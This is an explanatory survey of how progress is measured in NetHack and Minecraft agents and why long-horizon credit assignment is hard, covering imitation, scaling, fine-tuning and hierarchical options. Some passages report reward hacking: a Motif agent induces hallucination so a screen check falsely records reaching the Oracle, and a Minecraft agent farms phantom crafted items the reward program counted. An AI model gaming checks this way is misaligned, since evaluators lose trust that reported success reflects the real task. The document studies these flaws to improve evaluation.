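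An agent that fights well can often score more by staying near the top of the dungeon than by descending, because new monsters keep appearing on every level. Suppose it earns 0.1 points per decision step on a shallow level and has a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying at each step. If it stays there until it dies, it earns 2,000 points on average. Five levels further down, it earns 0.3 points per step but has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying, so it averages 600 points, plus 250 for the descent. Without discounting, staying earns more than twice as much. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the expected return is about 95 for staying and 450 for descending, so the agent should descend. In this example, giving distant rewards more weight makes the agent less likely to pursue the real goal.

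Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in the 2021 NetHack Challenge "camped" on early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. In *Motif*, however, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found that an agent trained only on score rushed downwards, collecting gold and the points for new levels. A likely explanation is that a weak fighter earns more by reaching a new level, which is worth 50 points, than by killing monsters worth only a few points each, while a strong fighter can keep earning points from kills for a long time.

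The score-trained agent also killed its pet in 99.4% of games. Killing the pet earns points and leaves more monsters for the agent to kill for points. Yet many successful NetHack strategies depend on looking after the pet.

A 2026 re-examination of the NetHack Learning Environment in ICLR Blogposts makes the more general objection that score has no upper limit, so an agent that maximised it perfectly would never finish the game. Doubling the score at ascension doesn't remove the problem, because an agent that could survive indefinitely would always gain by collecting more points first.

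### Dungeon depth

Depth is the number of the deepest level the hero reaches. Killing monsters on the first level does not increase it, but an agent can reach a great depth with a hero too weak to survive there. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) includes a run in which an agent based on the language model Claude Opus 5.5 dug down to level 11 without gaining an experience level. It died with a score of 576, of which 500 points came from depth. Level 11 is about twice as deep as the average for the best agents Küttler and colleagues trained on score.

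Average depth can also hide how an agent plays, since the average of very different games may resemble none of them. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) describes 3,402 games played by AutoAscend, a hand-written program. In some, AutoAscend spent a very long time on the first level and never went much further. In others, it descended quickly, as far as level 11.

Depth also doesn't show which branch of the dungeon the hero is in. The Gnomish Mines, a branch that starts near the top, lead down to a dead end, so a landmark on the main route is a better test of progress towards the Amulet. *MaestroMotif* (2024) uses Delphi, the level where the Oracle lives, because a hero must reach it to win but need not meet the Oracle.

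### Scout reward

The scout reward is one point for each map tile the agent uncovers for the first time. It encourages the agent to explore levels fully and then go down to new ones. Küttler and colleagues trained separate agents on score and on scout reward, and measured the score and depth each reached.

| Role | Score when trained on score | Score when trained on scout | Depth when trained on score | Depth when trained on scout |
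|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 748 | 372 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Valkyrie | 573 | 331 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Wizard | 314 | 222 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Tourist | 11 | 105 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

For three of the roles, agents trained on scout reward scored much lower but reached about the same depth. They fought less and gained fewer experience levels. This is not necessarily a fault, since experienced players sometimes delay gaining levels to avoid the stronger monsters that stronger heroes meet. For the tourist, a weak fighter, agents trained on scout reward scored almost ten times as high as those trained on score, most likely because new tiles provide frequent rewards even to an agent that seldom wins a fight.

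Frequent rewards for one task can also keep an agent from learning others. *SILG* (2021), a benchmark for agents that read text, mixed the scout, score and gold tasks. With the original rewards, the agent learned only to scout. *SILG* instead gave a reward of 1 for exceeding the human average for 50 steps on the same task, and −1 for ending the game without doing so.

ICLR Blogposts proposes scout reward as the main measure of progress. It informally observed that agents trained on this reward got significantly deeper into the dungeon and spent less time on the early levels. The dungeon has a limited number of tiles, so the total reward is finite, and a fixed bonus for ascension would make winning part of the best policy. That argument holds for an agent that gives distant rewards their full weight, but with $\gamma = 0.999$, a bonus tens of thousands of steps away would have almost no effect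 on the agent's current actions. Scout reward also encourages exploring dead ends, and it gives no credit for finding better armour unless the armour helps the hero live long enough to see more of the dungeon.

### BALROG progression

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, a set of games for testing language models, based their measure on human results. They took a large collection of human NetHack games and recorded the dungeon level and experience level reached in each, and whether the player won. Experience level measures the hero's power. It runs from 1 to 30 and rises mainly through killing monsters. From these records they estimated how often players who reached a given dungeon level $d$ went on to win, and did the same for each experience level $x$. An agent's progression is the higher of the two percentages:

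$$\text{progression} = 100 \times \max\{P(\text{win} \mid d),\ P(\text{win} \mid x)\}$$

The measure runs from 0% at the start of the game to 100% at ascension. Cupial's *NetHack Progression Metric*, a software package for calculating it, gives an example in which dungeon level 15 is worth 30% and experience level 12 is worth 33%. A hero who has reached both gets the higher figure, 33%.

Progression is easier to interpret than score, but it does not measure the agent's own chance of winning. Human players who reach dungeon level 15 usually have a hero strong enough to survive there and know what comes next. An agent that falls or digs its way down gets the same 30% without either advantage. The formula also uses only the higher of its two percentages, so a very low value for the other does not lower the result.

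Progression also changes too rarely to be a good training reward, according to ICLR Blogposts, although Cupial's package includes a version of the game that uses it as one. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) describes a compromise in which agents receive the change in score as their reward and progression is the main measure of how far they get.

### Two runs under every measure

The measures can rank the same two games in opposite orders. In the invented example below, one hero stays on the first four dungeon levels and reaches experience level 12 by killing monsters worth 20,000 experience points. The other hurries down to dungeon level 15, kills monsters worth 50 experience points and reaches only experience level 3. Both then die. The tile counts assume the first hero sees 500 tiles on each dungeon level and the second sees 200.

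| Measure | Hero who stays near the top | Hero who hurries down |
|---|---|---|
| Ascension | No | No |
| Points from kills | 80,000 | 200 |
| Points from depth | 150 | 700 |
| Points from gold, after the 10% loss | 180 | 270 |
| Total score | 80,330 | 1,170 |
| Deepest level | 4 | 15 |
| Scout reward | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| BALROG progression | 33% | 30% |

The first hero scored almost 70 times as much as the second, and more than three times the lowest possible winning score. The second hero did better on depth and scout reward. Their BALROG progression is almost equal, although the first hero is strong but has hardly begun the descent, and the second is deep in the dungeon with almost no means of surviving. Reporting score, depth and experience level separately would show the difference.

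### How an agent found the Oracle without leaving the first level

A program has to detect when the hero has reached a landmark, so this measure of progress, like a high score, may be open to faking. In the NetHack Learning Environment's Oracle task, the agent succeeds when the Oracle appears next to the hero. Of the agents that Küttler and colleagues trained, only one, playing a valkyrie, succeeded, and it did so by luck.

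Klissarov and colleagues did far better with Motif, a method that turns a language model's preferences between game messages into an extra reward. The original paper gives a success rate of about 30%, while Dharna and colleagues put it at 40%. But when the researchers looked at how the agent played, they found that it almost never went beyond the first level.

Instead, the agent survived for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which made the hero hallucinate. A hallucinating hero sees monsters as other creatures chosen at random, so the agent stopped fighting and stayed close to a monster, even if the monster attacked. Eventually the game might display that monster as the Oracle. The environment checked only the screen, so it would then record a success.

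The trick required a long series of actions before the task gave any reward, so the agent had learned something difficult, but its success rate did not show whether it could descend to the Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues then changed the test to count success only if the hero was not hallucinating. Motif agents still found the real Oracle, but less often. On the original test, a reworded prompt with almost the same meaning led an agent to learn the intended route. Agents trained on the task's reward alone never discovered the trick, so a flaw in an environment can go unnoticed until a more capable agent finds it.

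### What agents could not see or select

A low result can also come from the interface. ICLR Blogposts argues that most agents that don't process the game as language have had no practical way to use much of NetHack. Menus appear when a player picks an item from a pile, takes something out of a bag or casts a spell, but these agents saw menus only partly or not at all. An agent could open a menu by accident and keep pressing movement keys without detecting the menu. Even an agent that saw a prompt to choose an item had to match the letters in it to a separate inventory list, which many agents did not receive.

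The article proposes several fixes:

- **Text.** The agent reads whole words, using a vocabulary of the 3,000 most common words in messages from human games, instead of processing text letter by letter.
- **Menus.** The agent sees the contents of any open menu and can choose "option 1", "option 2" and so on, without learning which key selects which item.
- **Item prompts.** When the game asks which item to use, the program matches the letters to the items and offers them as options in the same way.
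- **Inventory.** The agent always sees what the hero is carrying.
- **Character.** The program looks up the hero's role, race and alignment at the start and keeps them visible throughout the game.

The researchers tested three of these changes in small levels built with MiniHack, a toolkit based on NetHack. In the menu test, the agent had to pick the gem named "pick me up" from a pile of two. In the item test, it had to drop the gem named "put me down" from its inventory. In the inventory test, it wore a ring that protected against either fire or cold and had to choose enemies to match the ring. Agents with the changes learned all three tasks. But in the full game, the changes together only modestly improved the scout reward of an agent trained with PPO.

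Earlier low scores are therefore weak evidence about long-term credit assignment. The first agents that Küttler and colleagues trained could only move, search, kick and eat, so they could not learn that a towel is useful against Medusa. Klissarov and colleagues found that even the eat command did not work for most inventory items, so they had to add a key that made the agent eat one at random.

The modest gain suggests that the interface was only part of the problem. The gain may have been limited because agents died before most items could make a difference, or because scout reward captures the benefit of good equipment only indirectly. Language models also had trouble with the game, even though they received the inventory as text. The best model that Paglieri and colleagues first tested averaged about 1.5% progression.

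### Measuring progress in Minecraft

The simplest measure in Minecraft is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent obtains a particular item, usually a diamond. It is easy to interpret, but it ignores how far the unsuccessful attempts got. It is also easy to confuse with the weaker claim that an agent has found a diamond at least once. Patil and colleagues' agent had a success rate of 0.1%, which gives it a 63% chance of finding at least one diamond in 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance in 5,000.

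Milestone scores give credit for partial progress, such as one point for each of the twelve items on the path to a diamond. But an average of six points could come from an agent that always reaches cobblestone and then stops, or from one that finds a diamond half the time and otherwise gets nothing. Reporting the success rate for every item distinguishes these two agents.

A score can also mislead when it counts easy and hard achievements equally. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, BALROG measures the share of 22 achievements that an agent completes. An agent can complete seven of them, or 32%, without making any tools, by collecting wood and a sapling, placing a table and a plant, eating a cow, drinking, and waking up after sleeping.

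A ladder also depends on how the program detects each item. Dharna and colleagues describe a flaw that affected Baker and colleagues' agent. If a player clicks on an item in Minecraft's recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item appears in the inventory although the player has not made it and can't use it. The reward program counted these phantom items, so the agent learned to collect them, and without a real crafting table it could not go on to make a pickaxe. The problem did not occur when training started from a version of the agent that had specialised in the first few minutes of human play. That version already tended to craft real tools, which led to larger rewards later.

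Task suites such as MineDojo cover more abilities, but an average score over thousands of tasks depends on which tasks the designers included. A high average on short tasks is weak evidence of ability on long ones. When a person or a model judges success, the result also depends on the judge.

Even two success rates for the same item may not be comparable if the time limits differ. If an agent needs 15,000 steps to make an iron pickaxe, the MineRL contest's limit of 18,000 steps leaves it 3,000 to look for a diamond. Hafner and colleagues' limit of 36,000 is twice as long but leaves 21,000 steps for the search, seven times as many.

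Faster block breaking makes exploration and credit assignment easier. If a log took one attack action instead of 60, an agent acting at random in front of a tree would often cut one by accident. Collecting its first three logs would take 3 attack actions instead of 180, leaving more time for everything else.

Crafting commands remove another part of the task, since the agent has to learn when to make a pickaxe but not how to use the crafting menu. The interface also affects which loopholes an agent can exploit, because one that crafts by command never opens the recipe book that produced the phantom items.

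## How far do agents that learn from reward or demonstrations get in NetHack?

Agents that learn NetHack from rewards or from recorded games usually die on the first few levels of the dungeon. The best of those trained between 2020 and 2024 averaged about 10,600 points with an easy character, the human monk. AutoAscend, the hand-written program that this agent first learned to imitate, averages about 17,300 with the same character. Researchers have since turned to agents that decide at several timescales and to language models, but these results are still useful for seeing what standard learning methods pick up from the game and what they miss.

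### The first learned agents (2020)

Küttler and colleagues trained their agents with IMPALA, a method in which many copies of the game run in parallel and one central learner updates the policy from all of them. The network received the hero's statistics and both the whole map and a 9-by-9 close-up of the hero's surroundings, and used an LSTM as memory.

A second set of agents trained with a novelty bonus called random network distillation, which uses two extra networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to predict the first one's output. The second network predicts poorly on unfamiliar observations, so its prediction error can serve as a reward for reaching something new. The table compares the two sets of agents on three tasks: finding the staircase down within 1,000 steps, reaching it with the hero's pet alongside, and scoring points.

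| Role | Staircase, no bonus | Staircase, bonus | Pet, no bonus | Pet, bonus | Score, no bonus | Score, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 77% | 91% | 62% | 74% | 748 | 780 |
| Valkyrie | 75% | 91% | 63% | 82% | 573 | 647 |
| Wizard | 80% | 67% | 67% | 70% | 314 | 352 |
| Tourist | 50% | 57% | 26% | 49% | 11 | 219 |

Even without the bonus, the agents learned to kick open locked doors and to search repeatedly for hidden passages. Both skills are hard to discover, because kicking a wall by mistake hurts the hero and most searches find nothing. Küttler and colleagues suggest that random dungeons helped, because the staircase is sometimes close to the starting point and an agent can learn skills in these easier games that it then uses in harder ones.

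The novelty bonus usually helped with nearby goals, but it made agents worse at finding food, and none of the agents trained with it found the Oracle. Agents trained on the bonus alone made no significant progress, even when they played the same dungeon every time. Novelty is a poor guide to what is worth doing in NetHack because almost everything is unfamiliar in every game, whereas an unfamiliar screen in Montezuma's Revenge usually means that the agent has reached a new room.

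These agents also died too early to reveal much about long-term credit assignment. The monk trained on score without the bonus survived 932 turns on average, a small fraction of the length of a winning game. Training also replaced each reward $r$ with $\tanh(r/100)$, which never exceeds 1, so a gain of 1,000 points counted only about 4% more than a gain of 200.

### The NetHack Challenge (2021)

The following year, Facebook AI Research and the contest platform AIcrowd ran a public competition at NeurIPS. Entrants could either train an agent or write a program by hand. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules and results. Each entry had 113 actions, covering the full keyboard, and had to play characters of every role. The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions, then by median score, then by mean score. The best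 15 entries in each track reached a final round, where each played 4,096 games.

The contest drew 483 registrations and 631 submissions. Hand-written programs without neural networks took the top three places, and the winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, almost three times that of the best entry with a neural network. Learned agents had still improved, with a median almost five times that of the 2020 baseline.

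No entry came close to winning the game. *The NetHack Challenge* reports more than half a million evaluation games without a win, although the best runs descended more than 20 levels and scored over 100,000 points. AutoAscend's results depended heavily on the role it played. It scored more than 30,000 in one in 20 of its games as a valkyrie, but weak roles such as the tourist pulled its median down. Because the ranking used the median, some teams kept weak characters on the top level, where many starved.

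The best entry in the neural track, RAPH, was largely hand-written. Its rules handled exploration, food and possessions, and a neural network took over when a monster came into view. To train the network, the team cut out everything between fights and joined the fights together, so the network had a much shorter problem to learn.

Team KakaoBrain relied much more on learning. It trained each policy from scratch for 10 billion steps, ten times as many as Küttler and colleagues had used, and used separate agents for five of the harder roles. It also split the keyboard into separate choices of action, direction, item and spell, because the same key can mean different things at different moments.

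### What AutoAscend's programmers supplied

AutoAscend follows routines that its programmers wrote, rather than learning how to play. There are many of these routines, which the programmers call strategies, and each has one purpose, such as exploring a level, fighting or solving a puzzle. A strategy can take many steps, and a more urgent one can interrupt it. If a monster appears while the hero is exploring, the program switches to combat, and if the hero is then badly hurt, it switches to emergency healing. A learned agent that picks one key at a time has to discover such behaviour. Even throwing a dagger, which AutoAscend treats as a single action, takes such an agent three keys in the right order.

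AutoAscend also records the layout of earlier levels, where the stairs lead, which items lie where, how old each corpse is and how often it has searched each tile. It can identify unknown items by combining clues such as a shop's price and the effect of engraving with a wand. An LSTM has to learn which of these facts to store, and they may not be useful until thousands of steps later.

AutoAscend's programmers also drew on NetHack's source code and guides. They used the game's own formulas to calculate the damage from each attack. In a fight, AutoAscend scores 34 possible actions and takes the one with the highest score. It also dips long swords into fountains, which can turn one into Excalibur, a powerful weapon. The programmers already knew that this helps in later fights, whereas a learned agent would have to try it often enough to succeed and then connect the dip with fights won much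 later.

Its rules for food are simple:

1. Eat fresh, safe corpses until the hero is full.
2. If there are none, eat carried food once the hero is hungry.
3. As a last resort, pray when the hero starts fainting from hunger, but not within 500 turns of the last prayer.

The team found that these rules helped weak fighters in particular. Even so, the hero fainted from hunger in 93% of AutoAscend's games in the final round, and 32% of the games ended while it was unconscious.

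Hambro and colleagues conclude that hand-written programs used long-term relationships in the game well, but that learning such relationships and assigning credit remained open problems. The contest doesn't isolate how much of the gap came from credit assignment, because AutoAscend also had better memory, more convenient actions and a great deal of prior knowledge.

### Learning from recorded games (2022–2023)

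Recorded games can provide some of this knowledge without anyone writing rules. *Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) released two large collections of games, one played by humans on a public server and one played by AutoAscend.

| | Human players | AutoAscend |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 1,511,228 | 109,545 |
| Recorded steps | 9.9 billion | 3.5 billion |
| Mean score | 127,218 | 10,105 |
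| Median score | 836 | 5,422 |
| Median length in turns | 3,766 | 20,414 |
| Includes the keys pressed | No | Yes |

The human mean is so much higher than the median because a few players win with very high scores while most games end early. AutoAscend would rank in the top 15% of the 48,454 human players by mean score, but many of them played only a few games. It would rank in the top third of players who had ever got beyond a beginner's score.

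The human games include wins, but they record only what appeared on the screen, so an agent has to infer which keys the player pressed before it can copy them. Much of the later work therefore imitated AutoAscend, whose keypresses are recorded. This made training easier, but AutoAscend doesn't reach the late game, so the agents had no examples of it to learn from.

Playing the human monk, a network trained by behavioural cloning to predict AutoAscend's next key averaged about 1,060 points. Hambro and colleagues also tested offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded rewards to estimate the value of actions without playing the game during training. These agents averaged under 400 points. One likely reason is that they have to estimate the value of actions AutoAscend never took and can't correct mistakes by trying those actions. Agents that combined imitation with practice in the game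 did better, averaging up to about 2,800 points.

In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus investigated why the gap remained. They modified AutoAscend to record its current strategy along with each key it pressed. Ordinary recordings leave out the strategy, although the same screen can require different keys depending on whether the program is exploring or looking for food. They then tested a hierarchy of actions based on these strategy labels, different network designs, and reinforcement learning after imitation. These changes helped, but larger models and more data alone did not bring the agents close to AutoAscend. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, averaged 1,974 points with the human monk when trained only on recordings.

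### What more data and computing power added

Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, took scaling further. They collected about 55 billion steps of AutoAscend's play and trained Transformers of ten sizes to predict its keys. The training minimised the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

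where $a_t$ is the key AutoAscend pressed, $h_t$ is the history of the game up to that point, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. If the network gives the right key a probability of 0.5, the loss for that step is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, it is 0.11.

The computation needed for training is roughly $C = 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of weights that the experiment scales and $D$ is the number of training steps in the data. Tuyls and colleagues searched for the $N$ and $D$ that gave the lowest loss at each value of $C$, and found that the best $N$ grew as $C^{0.61}$ and the best $D$ as $C^{0.39}$. With 100 times as much computation, the network should be about 17 times as large and trained on about six times as much data. Agents with lower loss also tended to score higher, so the team could forecast how well a larger agent would play before training it.

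Their best agent averaged 7,784 points with the human monk. The best earlier agent trained only on recordings had averaged 4,504, with the help of a pretrained language model. Scale therefore made a large difference, but the new agent still scored less than half of AutoAscend's 17,274. The fitted curves rose to the score of the player being copied in Atari games, but levelled off well below it in NetHack.

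Tuyls and colleagues suspect that the agent lacks information that AutoAscend uses. Its predictions kept improving as they gave it more past steps, up to 4,096, about a seventh of a typical AutoAscend game. Adding the hero's inventory, which most earlier imitators had not received, also helped. Copying involves no credit assignment, because the agent learns from AutoAscend's keypresses and ignores rewards. The shortfall must therefore have other causes, such as missing information or the build-up of small mistakes. An agent that picked the right key 99.9% of the time would still make about 28 mistakes in a typical AutoAscend game of 28,181 steps. Any of them could lead to a situation that AutoAscend would have avoided and that the recordings do not cover.

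The same study estimated how much training an agent learning from rewards alone would need to reach the average human score of 127,000. One method of extrapolation gave a network with 4.4 billion weights and 13.2 trillion steps of play, and the other gave 67 billion weights and 0.93 trillion steps. Both imply roughly $5 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, about five million times as many as the largest experiment behind the forecast used. Extrapolating that far makes the forecast little more than a guess, especially since a trend in early scores may not continue into parts of the game that no agent has reached.

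### How further training can erase skills (2024)

An agent trained by imitation can then be trained on rewards, which researchers call fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) tried this with an LSTM-based agent that Tuyls and colleagues had also trained to imitate AutoAscend. The agent averaged 5,218 points playing the human monk, but its average fell to 647 after ordinary fine-tuning with PPO. An agent trained on rewards alone scored 776.

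An agent trained by imitation rarely leaves the first level, so almost all its experience early in fine-tuning comes from there. Each update changes weights that the network also uses on deeper levels, so the agent gradually forgets how to play them. If it later reaches those levels, it plays badly and soon dies, which gives it little chance to relearn.

Wołczyk and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem. An agent on a line has to walk right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. It observes $o = -c$ on the way out and $o = c$ on the way back, and it moves right with probability

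$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wo + b)}}$$

Suppose earlier training covered only the way back and left the agent with $w = 0$ and $b = -3$. It moves right only 5% of the time on both legs. To reach the apple, it has to raise $b$, say to 3. But it then also moves right 95% of the time when it should be walking home. If it had instead learned $b = 0$ and $wc = -3$ on the way back, it would move in the correct direction 95% of the time on both legs and have nothing to unlearn. In the experiments, forgetting grew worse as the apple was moved further away, because the agent took longer to reach the part of the task it already knew.

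They tested three remedies in NetHack:

- **Elastic weight consolidation** penalises changes to the weights that mattered most to the original imitator.
- **Behavioural cloning during fine-tuning** penalises the agent for choosing differently from the imitator in situations taken from AutoAscend's recorded games.
- **Kickstarting** applies the same kind of penalty in the situations that the agent meets in its own games. The penalty gradually fades, so the agent becomes freer to depart from the imitator.

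The kickstarting penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_*(s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(s)\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_*$ is the original imitator, $\pi_\theta$ is the agent in training, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart their action probabilities are. Each agent then played 1,000 test games.

| Training | Mean score | Mean turns | Mean dungeon level |
|---|---|---|---|
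| From rewards alone | 776 | 6,696 | 1.06 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 647 | 7,756 | 1.02 |
| With elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 | 16,725 | 1.41 |
| With behavioural cloning | 7,610 | 22,895 | 1.70 |
| With kickstarting | 10,588 | 24,436 | 2.66 |

Kickstarting doubled the imitator's score and brought it to 61% of AutoAscend's, but most of the gain came from surviving longer near the top of the dungeon. The kickstarted monk lived 26 times as long as Küttler and colleagues' monk and scored far higher, but got only about half as deep on average. These results also cover only the monk, which Wołczyk and colleagues chose partly because it needs little inventory management.

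Forgetting matters most for skills whose benefits come late. Sokoban, a side branch of the dungeon, is a series of puzzles in which the hero pushes boulders into pits. Solving them earns no immediate points but gives access to equipment that helps for the rest of the game. Wołczyk and colleagues tested this skill separately by loading saved games in which AutoAscend had just entered the branch. Ordinary fine-tuning erased the skill, and kickstarting had trouble preserving it because the agent never reached Sokoban in its own early games. Behavioural cloning preserved it by continuing to train the agent on AutoAscend's solutions.

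In full games, however, the agent trained with behavioural cloning almost never filled a Sokoban pit, because it rarely reached the branch. It therefore gained nothing from the skill it had retained, and the agent trained with kickstarting did better.

Wołczyk and colleagues' agents learned from stretches of only 32 steps at a time, so credit for anything later had to pass through the value function. Games that ended before the hero could use the equipment from Sokoban gave that function little information about Sokoban's value. Discounting can't explain why the agents failed to value Sokoban, because with $\gamma$ set to 0.999999, a reward 10,000 steps away kept 99% of its weight.

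### Has anything other than a human won?

BotHack, a program written by Jan Krajíček, won an older version of NetHack in January 2015. A trick called pudding farming helped it. A black pudding splits in two when the hero hits it with an iron weapon, so a player can keep creating and killing puddings. BotHack did this to gain experience levels and collect the items the puddings left behind, which made the late game much easier.

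NetHack's developers have since removed the trick. They also blocked the method of SWAGGINZZZ, a 2019 program that manipulated the game's random numbers to get favourable results. At the time of the 2021 contest, Hambro and colleagues knew of no program that had ascended in version 3.6.6, which the contest used. BotHack's win is also weak evidence about learning, because its programmer supplied the strategy and the program did not have to discover that farming puddings would help later.

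No learned agent is known to have won NetHack. Matthews and colleagues still called the game unsolved in April 2026, although Küttler and colleagues define "solved" so strictly that an agent could win occasionally without meeting the definition. Scores published since April are low. In October 2026, *Agent Plasticity* reported a game in which an agent based on the language model Claude Opus 5.5 scored 25,822 points, while the average winning human game scores about seven million.

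## Does deciding at several timescales help in NetHack?

Most learned NetHack agents are "flat", meaning that a single policy chooses one key at a time. A hierarchical agent splits the work between a controller, which chooses a behaviour such as healing or exploring, and a lower-level policy, which presses the keys. In the largest experiments so far, hierarchical agents scored higher than flat agents and reached more parts of the dungeon. The reason is less clear, because in a 2026 experiment the controller showed little sign of benefiting from looking further ahead.

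### Options and the decisions they save

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh formalised these longer behaviours as options in 1999. An option $\omega$ has three parts:

$$\omega = (\mathcal{I}_\omega, \pi_\omega, \beta_\omega)$$

The initiation set $\mathcal{I}_\omega$ contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The policy $\pi_\omega$ chooses actions while the option runs, and the termination rule $\beta_\omega(s)$ gives the probability that the option ends in state $s$. For an option that takes the hero downstairs, the initiation set could be every state in which the hero knows where a staircase is. The policy would move the hero to the staircase and down it, and the termination rule would be 1 on a new level and 0 everywhere else.

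The controller, written $\pi_\Omega$, picks an option, waits until it ends and then picks another. If a game lasts 10,000 steps and every option runs for 100 steps, the controller makes 100 decisions instead of 10,000. If the only reward comes at the end and the agent makes one-step updates, credit reaches the first decision after 100 successful games instead of 10,000.

Each decision also has a larger effect, which makes it easier to measure. In the earlier example, an agent needed about 80,000 games with an action and 80,000 without it to measure an effect of 1 on a return with a standard deviation of 100. If an option combines 100 such actions and adds 100 to the return, eight games with it and eight without give the same relative precision.

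Options also reduce discounting if the designer applies the discount factor once per decision instead of once per game step. With $\gamma = 0.999$ applied at every game step, a reward 10,000 steps away keeps 0.0045% of its weight, however few decisions the controller makes. If the controller makes about 100 decisions over those steps and the discount applies once per decision, the reward keeps 90%.

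In their overview of the field, Klissarov and colleagues make the usual case for hierarchy in long tasks, which is that an agent can find the origin of an outcome more efficiently by passing credit between high-level decisions than between single actions. They also list better exploration as a benefit, but warn that poorly chosen options can slow learning or rule out the best policy. The lower-level policies must also be supplied or trained. *Hierarchical Kickstarting for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, an early study based on NetHack by Samvelyan, Parker-Holder and colleagues, found that agents did much better on complex tasks when they started with useful skills. Later work has tried to train the skills as well.

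### Motif: rewards from a language model's preferences

An agent needs a reward for each skill it trains. Motif, the 2023 method whose agent learned to hallucinate the Oracle, gets a reward from a language model that never plays the game. Motif trains a single flat policy, but later hierarchical agents have used its rewards.

Klissarov and colleagues first collected games from agents at different stages of training. NetHack shows a text message on about 10% to 20% of screens, such as "The door opens." The researchers showed pairs of messages to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and asked which was the better sign of progress. The model could also choose neither. A small network then learned a reward $r$ for each message that fitted these choices. It assumes that the language model prefers message $a$ to message $b$ with probability

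$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

If one message has a reward of 2 and the other 0, the predicted preference for the first is 88%.

During play, the agent receives this reward whenever a message appears. Motif ignores rewards below a threshold and divides the others by $N^\beta$, where $N$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. With $\beta = 1$, the fourth appearance of "The door opens." would earn a quarter as much as the first. Without this reduction, an agent could keep collecting reward by repeating an easy action that produces a favoured message.

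An agent trained only on Motif's reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and training on both rewards together did better still. Motif agents also made significant progress on tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth dungeon level. Neither agents trained on the task reward alone nor agents with a novelty bonus ever succeeded at these tasks. Changing the prompt also changed the agent's behaviour, and a prompt that favoured combat led it to kill two and a half times as many monsters.

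Klissarov and colleagues suggest that Motif eases credit assignment because it rewards events that are likely to lead to progress later. A door may lead to a staircase hundreds of steps away, but the agent gets a reward as soon as the door opens. The link between the door and later progress comes from the language model, so the agent doesn't have to learn it from delayed rewards. The reward also guides exploration, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

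### MaestroMotif: five skills and a program to choose between them

*MaestroMotif* extended the method to a hierarchy in 2024. Its designers described five skills in words:

- The Discoverer explores a level, collects items and survives fights.
- The Descender looks for stairs down.
- The Ascender looks for stairs up.
- The Merchant trades with shopkeepers.
- The Worshipper uses altars to find out whether items are cursed.

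Llama 3.1 compared game situations to produce a separate reward for each skill. Messages alone gave too little context, so the model's input also included the hero's dungeon level and experience level, and how the situation had changed over the previous 100 steps. A larger version wrote Python code for the initiation and termination rules, and for a controller that switched between the skills during training. When a user later described a task in words, the model wrote a new controller for it, and the skills needed no further training.

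The table gives the share of games in which agents reached three places. Minetown is a settlement inside the Gnomish Mines.

| Destination | MaestroMotif | Motif, trained for the destination | PPO, trained on task reward and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

In a harder task, the agent had to find the Mines, eat there once the hero was hungry, and then return to the main dungeon and reach Delphi. *MaestroMotif* reports success in 7.9% of games, while Motif and a language model choosing the keys directly never succeeded. The order of events matters over thousands of steps, but a program can track it with only a few variables. The agent therefore did not learn the long-range part of the task from rewards.

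The skills had to be trained together, because most of them failed to learn when each had its own training games. A Merchant that starts every game on the first level has to learn to explore and descend before it can practise trading. In shared games, the Discoverer and the Descender improved first and took the hero to places where the Merchant and the Worshipper could practise.

### Scalable Option Learning: training the controller too

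A hand-written or generated controller cannot learn a better way to combine its skills. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained the controller and the options together, using a method called SOL. Earlier methods that did this ran NetHack at 55 to 1,200 steps per second on the same hardware. At the fastest of these speeds, the 30 billion steps in the paper's main experiment would have taken more than nine months. SOL ran at 43,000 steps per second, compared with 50,000 for a flat agent. It is this fast mainly because one neural network represents the controller and all the options and can process them in the same batch.

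SOL works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a reward for each option. In NetHack there were two, the change in score and the change in the hero's health.
2. The controller looks at the game and chooses an option and a length of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 steps. The length replaces a separate termination rule, and any option can start in any state.
3. The chosen option acts for that number of steps and learns from its own reward. When it stops, the value function estimates what it would have earned by continuing, so its training does not depend on which option comes next.
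4. The controller receives the sum of the task rewards earned while the option ran. In NetHack, the task reward was the change in score.
5. The controller chooses again.

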